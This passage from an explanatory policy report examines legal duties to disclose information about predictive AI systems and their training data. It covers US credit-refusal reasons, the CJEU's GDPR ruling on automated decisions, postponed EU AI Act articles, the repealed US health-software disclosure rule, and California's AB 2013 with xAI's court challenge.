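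Secrecy does not always protect a developer once it is sued. In September 2026 a federal judge in California doubted Meta's statement that it had trained an AI tool on only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period, according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Secrecy also shifts scrutiny onto more open developers. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* points out that journalists who wanted to know what was in ChatGPT's training data had to analyse a public dataset instead.

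Most of these risks shrink if a maker shows the information only to an auditor, a regulator or a court. An auditor can check a table with small counts or the exact weights of a model without publishing either. But everyone else then has to trust the auditor, and an applicant still needs a reason specific enough to dispute.

### Duties on predictive systems

Laws on predictive systems divide the information among these audiences in different ways.

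| Rule | Main recipient | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US credit rules: reasons for a refusal | Applicant | In force, with less federal enforcement |
| EU data protection law: logic of an automated decision | Person affected | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 10: quality of training data | Nobody directly; authorities can check | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 13: instructions for use | Organisation using the system | Postponed to the same dates |
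| EU AI Act, Article 86: explanation of a decision | Person affected | Not postponed, but of uncertain effect |
| US health software rule: data and inputs of predictive tools | Clinicians and other users | Due to end in late December 2026 |

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were refused credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that citing internal policy or a failure to reach the qualifying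 score is not enough.

A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The commentary also advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

Lenders have some choice of method, too. They may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people who only just passed. The two comparisons can produce different reasons, as in this invented example:

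| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for all applicants | Shortfall | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 32 | 12 | 24 | 4 |
| Credit history | 30 | 38 | 8 | 41 | 11 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 16 | 11 | 14 | 9 |

The main reason for the rejection is income if the lender compares the applicant with all other applicants, and credit history if it compares them with those who barely passed. Both answers are accurate, but an applicant who wants to pass next time would probably learn more from the second comparison.

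In a 2022 circular, the CFPB took the position that these duties apply in full to complex algorithms, and that a lender could not excuse itself by arguing that its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand", as quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault. The agency withdrew this circular and a related one from 2023 in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives no reason specific to either circular. Such guidance was never binding, so the duty to give accurate reasons survives its withdrawal. But the agency also announced that it would cut its enforcement back to what statutes require, leaving more to the states and other federal regulators.

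A later change makes the reasons less useful to some applicants. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that on 21 July 2026 the regulation stopped recognising claims based on the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because it disadvantaged one group. In November the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending (PYMNTS, *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). An applicant might now learn that rental history led to the refusal, suspect that this factor disadvantages people of their race, and have no claim under Regulation B on that ground alone.

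Nothing in these rules entitles an applicant to a description of the training data.

### The logic of automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The leading case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the company relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although CK's credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained the decision adequately, and another asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what an adequate explanation would be.

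The CJEU ruled in February 2025, in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (case C-203/22), that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data concisely and intelligibly. It does not have to hand over the algorithm, as Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes, and a complicated formula would not count as an explanation. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

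Such an answer would be a counterfactual explanation, so it is sure to be informative only if no smaller change would have altered the result.

The Court rejected a blanket exemption for trade secrets. According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access if it would endanger a trade secret. Stibbe's *CJEU confirms “right of explanation”* describes how a company that wants to withhold something must show it to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. This puts into law the idea of disclosing secrets only to an auditor, and the court or authority decides how much the person may see.

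The right concerns what a company did with one person's data, so it offers no obvious way to find out who else was in the training set. Someone in group B could use it to learn that the face classifier would have answered "happy" if they had belonged to group A, but not how the classifier came to treat the two groups differently. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that would affect both access requests and automated decisions.

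### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates training data directly. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include models that assess people's creditworthiness, software that recognises emotions, and many medical devices. Three of its articles matter most here, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text.

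Article 10 requires training, validation and test data that are "relevant, sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. Developers must also examine the data for biases likely to harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination. A developer who properly examined the 1,000 faces would find that group predicts emotion. But Article 10 does not require anyone to publish a description of the data.

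Under Article 13, organisations that use a system (the Act calls them deployers) must be able "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must cover known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups and relevant information about the training data. How much a deployer such as a hospital learns will depend on how developers and regulators interpret "where appropriate".

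Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and of the decision's main elements. According to an introductory passage of the Act that Springlex reproduces, the right covers decisions based "mainly" on a system's output, so it could help a borrower whose loan officer made the final decision but largely followed the model. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it (*Article 86*).

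European Union lawmakers postponed much of this in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explaining that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. Articles 10 and 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, a developer can keep selling a type of system already on the market without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. For example, a loan model launched in November 2027 could remain outside Article 10 for years.

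Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amended timetable reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113* lists no later date for it. Its effect is uncertain because lawmakers postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply.

The same amendments make it easier for developers to get the demographic labels they need to find bias. A new Article 4a lets them use sensitive data, such as race, to detect and correct bias if no other data would do. They must not give other parties access to the data and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. These conditions protect the people in the dataset but would make it harder for an outside auditor to confirm the developer's counts later.

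### The American rule on predictive tools in health records

One American rule came close to the full proposal that makers should disclose both their data and their features. It applied to federally certified health record software, which hospitals need to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, if such software offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, its users had to have access to 31 "source attributes". These included the tool's developer and funder, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data and its performance (Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026)). They also included whether the tool used demographic data or information on patients' social circumstances (HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024)). The aim was to let users judge whether a tool was fair, valid and safe (Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces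 New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024)).

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the agency in charge, has now abolished the requirement. Its new rule, HTI-5, takes effect 60 days after publication on 28 October 2026, with some parts following on 1 January 2027 (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). Although ONC removed 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria rather than the 34 it first proposed (Vaidya, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, 2026), it still ended the required disclosures about predictive tools.

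The agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness when it proposed the change, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. Experiments on explanations partly support this doubt, since detailed information often fails to improve decisions. But a lack of evidence after less than two years does not show that the disclosures were useless. Their most important readers may have been hospital committees rather than clinicians in the middle of a shift. A committee choosing between two sepsis alerts could have used the description of the training data to see which alert was developed on patients like its own. Hospitals can still ask for this information when negotiating contracts, though a small hospital may have little power to insist.

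### What developers disclose when the law requires a summary

No jurisdiction covered here requires the maker of a predictive model to publish a summary of its training data. California and the EU require this of companies that make generative models, which produce text, images or other content. Their experience suggests what a similar duty for predictive models might achieve.

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022. Popular AI describes the 12 topics that disclosures must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and kinds of data points, the dates of collection, any cleaning, and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material. Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026) point out in *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* that the duty extends to companies that substantially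 modify someone else's model, including by fine-tuning it. The law has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and lists broad sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives 2018 as the approximate start of collection. Orr points out that copyright holders cannot use the summary to find out whether their work is in the data, and readers cannot use it to compare how the data might affect different populations.

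The EU requires AI providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training data. The duty took effect in August 2025, shortly after officials issued a template for the summary (Maynard, *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*). Open Future criticizes the template for accepting broad ranges for dataset size and asking for little about licensed data (*A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*). By March 2026 only four providers had published a summary, all makers of small or open-source models (ADAPT Centre, *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*, 2026). The Commission began enforcing these rules only in August 2026, so providers had faced little risk of penalties up to then.

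Voluntary disclosure has not filled the gap. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they reveal about their models. According to Orr, it found in December 2025 that training data remained among the most opaque subjects, particularly how companies acquire the data and what the data are like.

xAI is trying to have the California law struck down. It argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, is too vague, and takes trade secrets without compensation. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The judge treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which the state may regulate more freely than other speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. One judge asked California's lawyer where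 the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the law remains in effect.

The case matters for predictive systems too. LawAI explains that the standard the court chooses may affect other transparency laws, because an American government regulates a company's speech when it makes the company publish facts about its product. A duty to publish a loan model's training data would raise the same question of which standard applies.

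### Whether summaries disclose the right things

Orr argues that more detailed summaries would still not make companies accountable, because a list of what is in a dataset does not explain why it is there. For example, AI companies collect web pages with programs called crawlers, but outsiders don't know how these programs choose which pages to visit. Research suggests that crawlers can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. A reader told only that a company used "publicly available internet data" can't see these choices or object to them. Orr calls the present summaries a kind of theatre, borrowing a phrase from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek.

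California argues more modestly that summaries of training data help people compare systems and work out where biases and limitations might come from. Popular AI notes that an illustrator who wonders whether Grok learned from a particular drawing may at least get the name of a source and a range of dates to check. In Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, supporters of the law compare it to rules that let people know what is in their breakfast cereal.

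The comparison works only if the summary is as specific as a food label, and OpenAI's is not. If AB 2013 applied to the face classifier, the developer could truthfully report the dates and say that the data was 1,000 photographs from wedding albums and news archives, labelled "happy" or "sad". The law would not require the developer to report how many people in each group were happy or sad. Asking why the developer chose these sources, as Orr would, might lead someone to notice that photographs of weddings and disasters differ in mood as well as in who appears in them.

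But reasons are harder to check than counts. If a developer says it chose its photographs for their variety, an auditor could not easily prove otherwise, but the auditor could soon detect a false table by checking a sample of the photographs. Reasons are therefore useful alongside facts about the data, but a poor substitute for them. For a supervised model, the most useful facts may also be among the least risky to publish. The face classifier's table of emotion by group consists of four numbers, none of them small enough to identify anybody, and publishing it would not help a rival copy the model or a photographer bring a claim.
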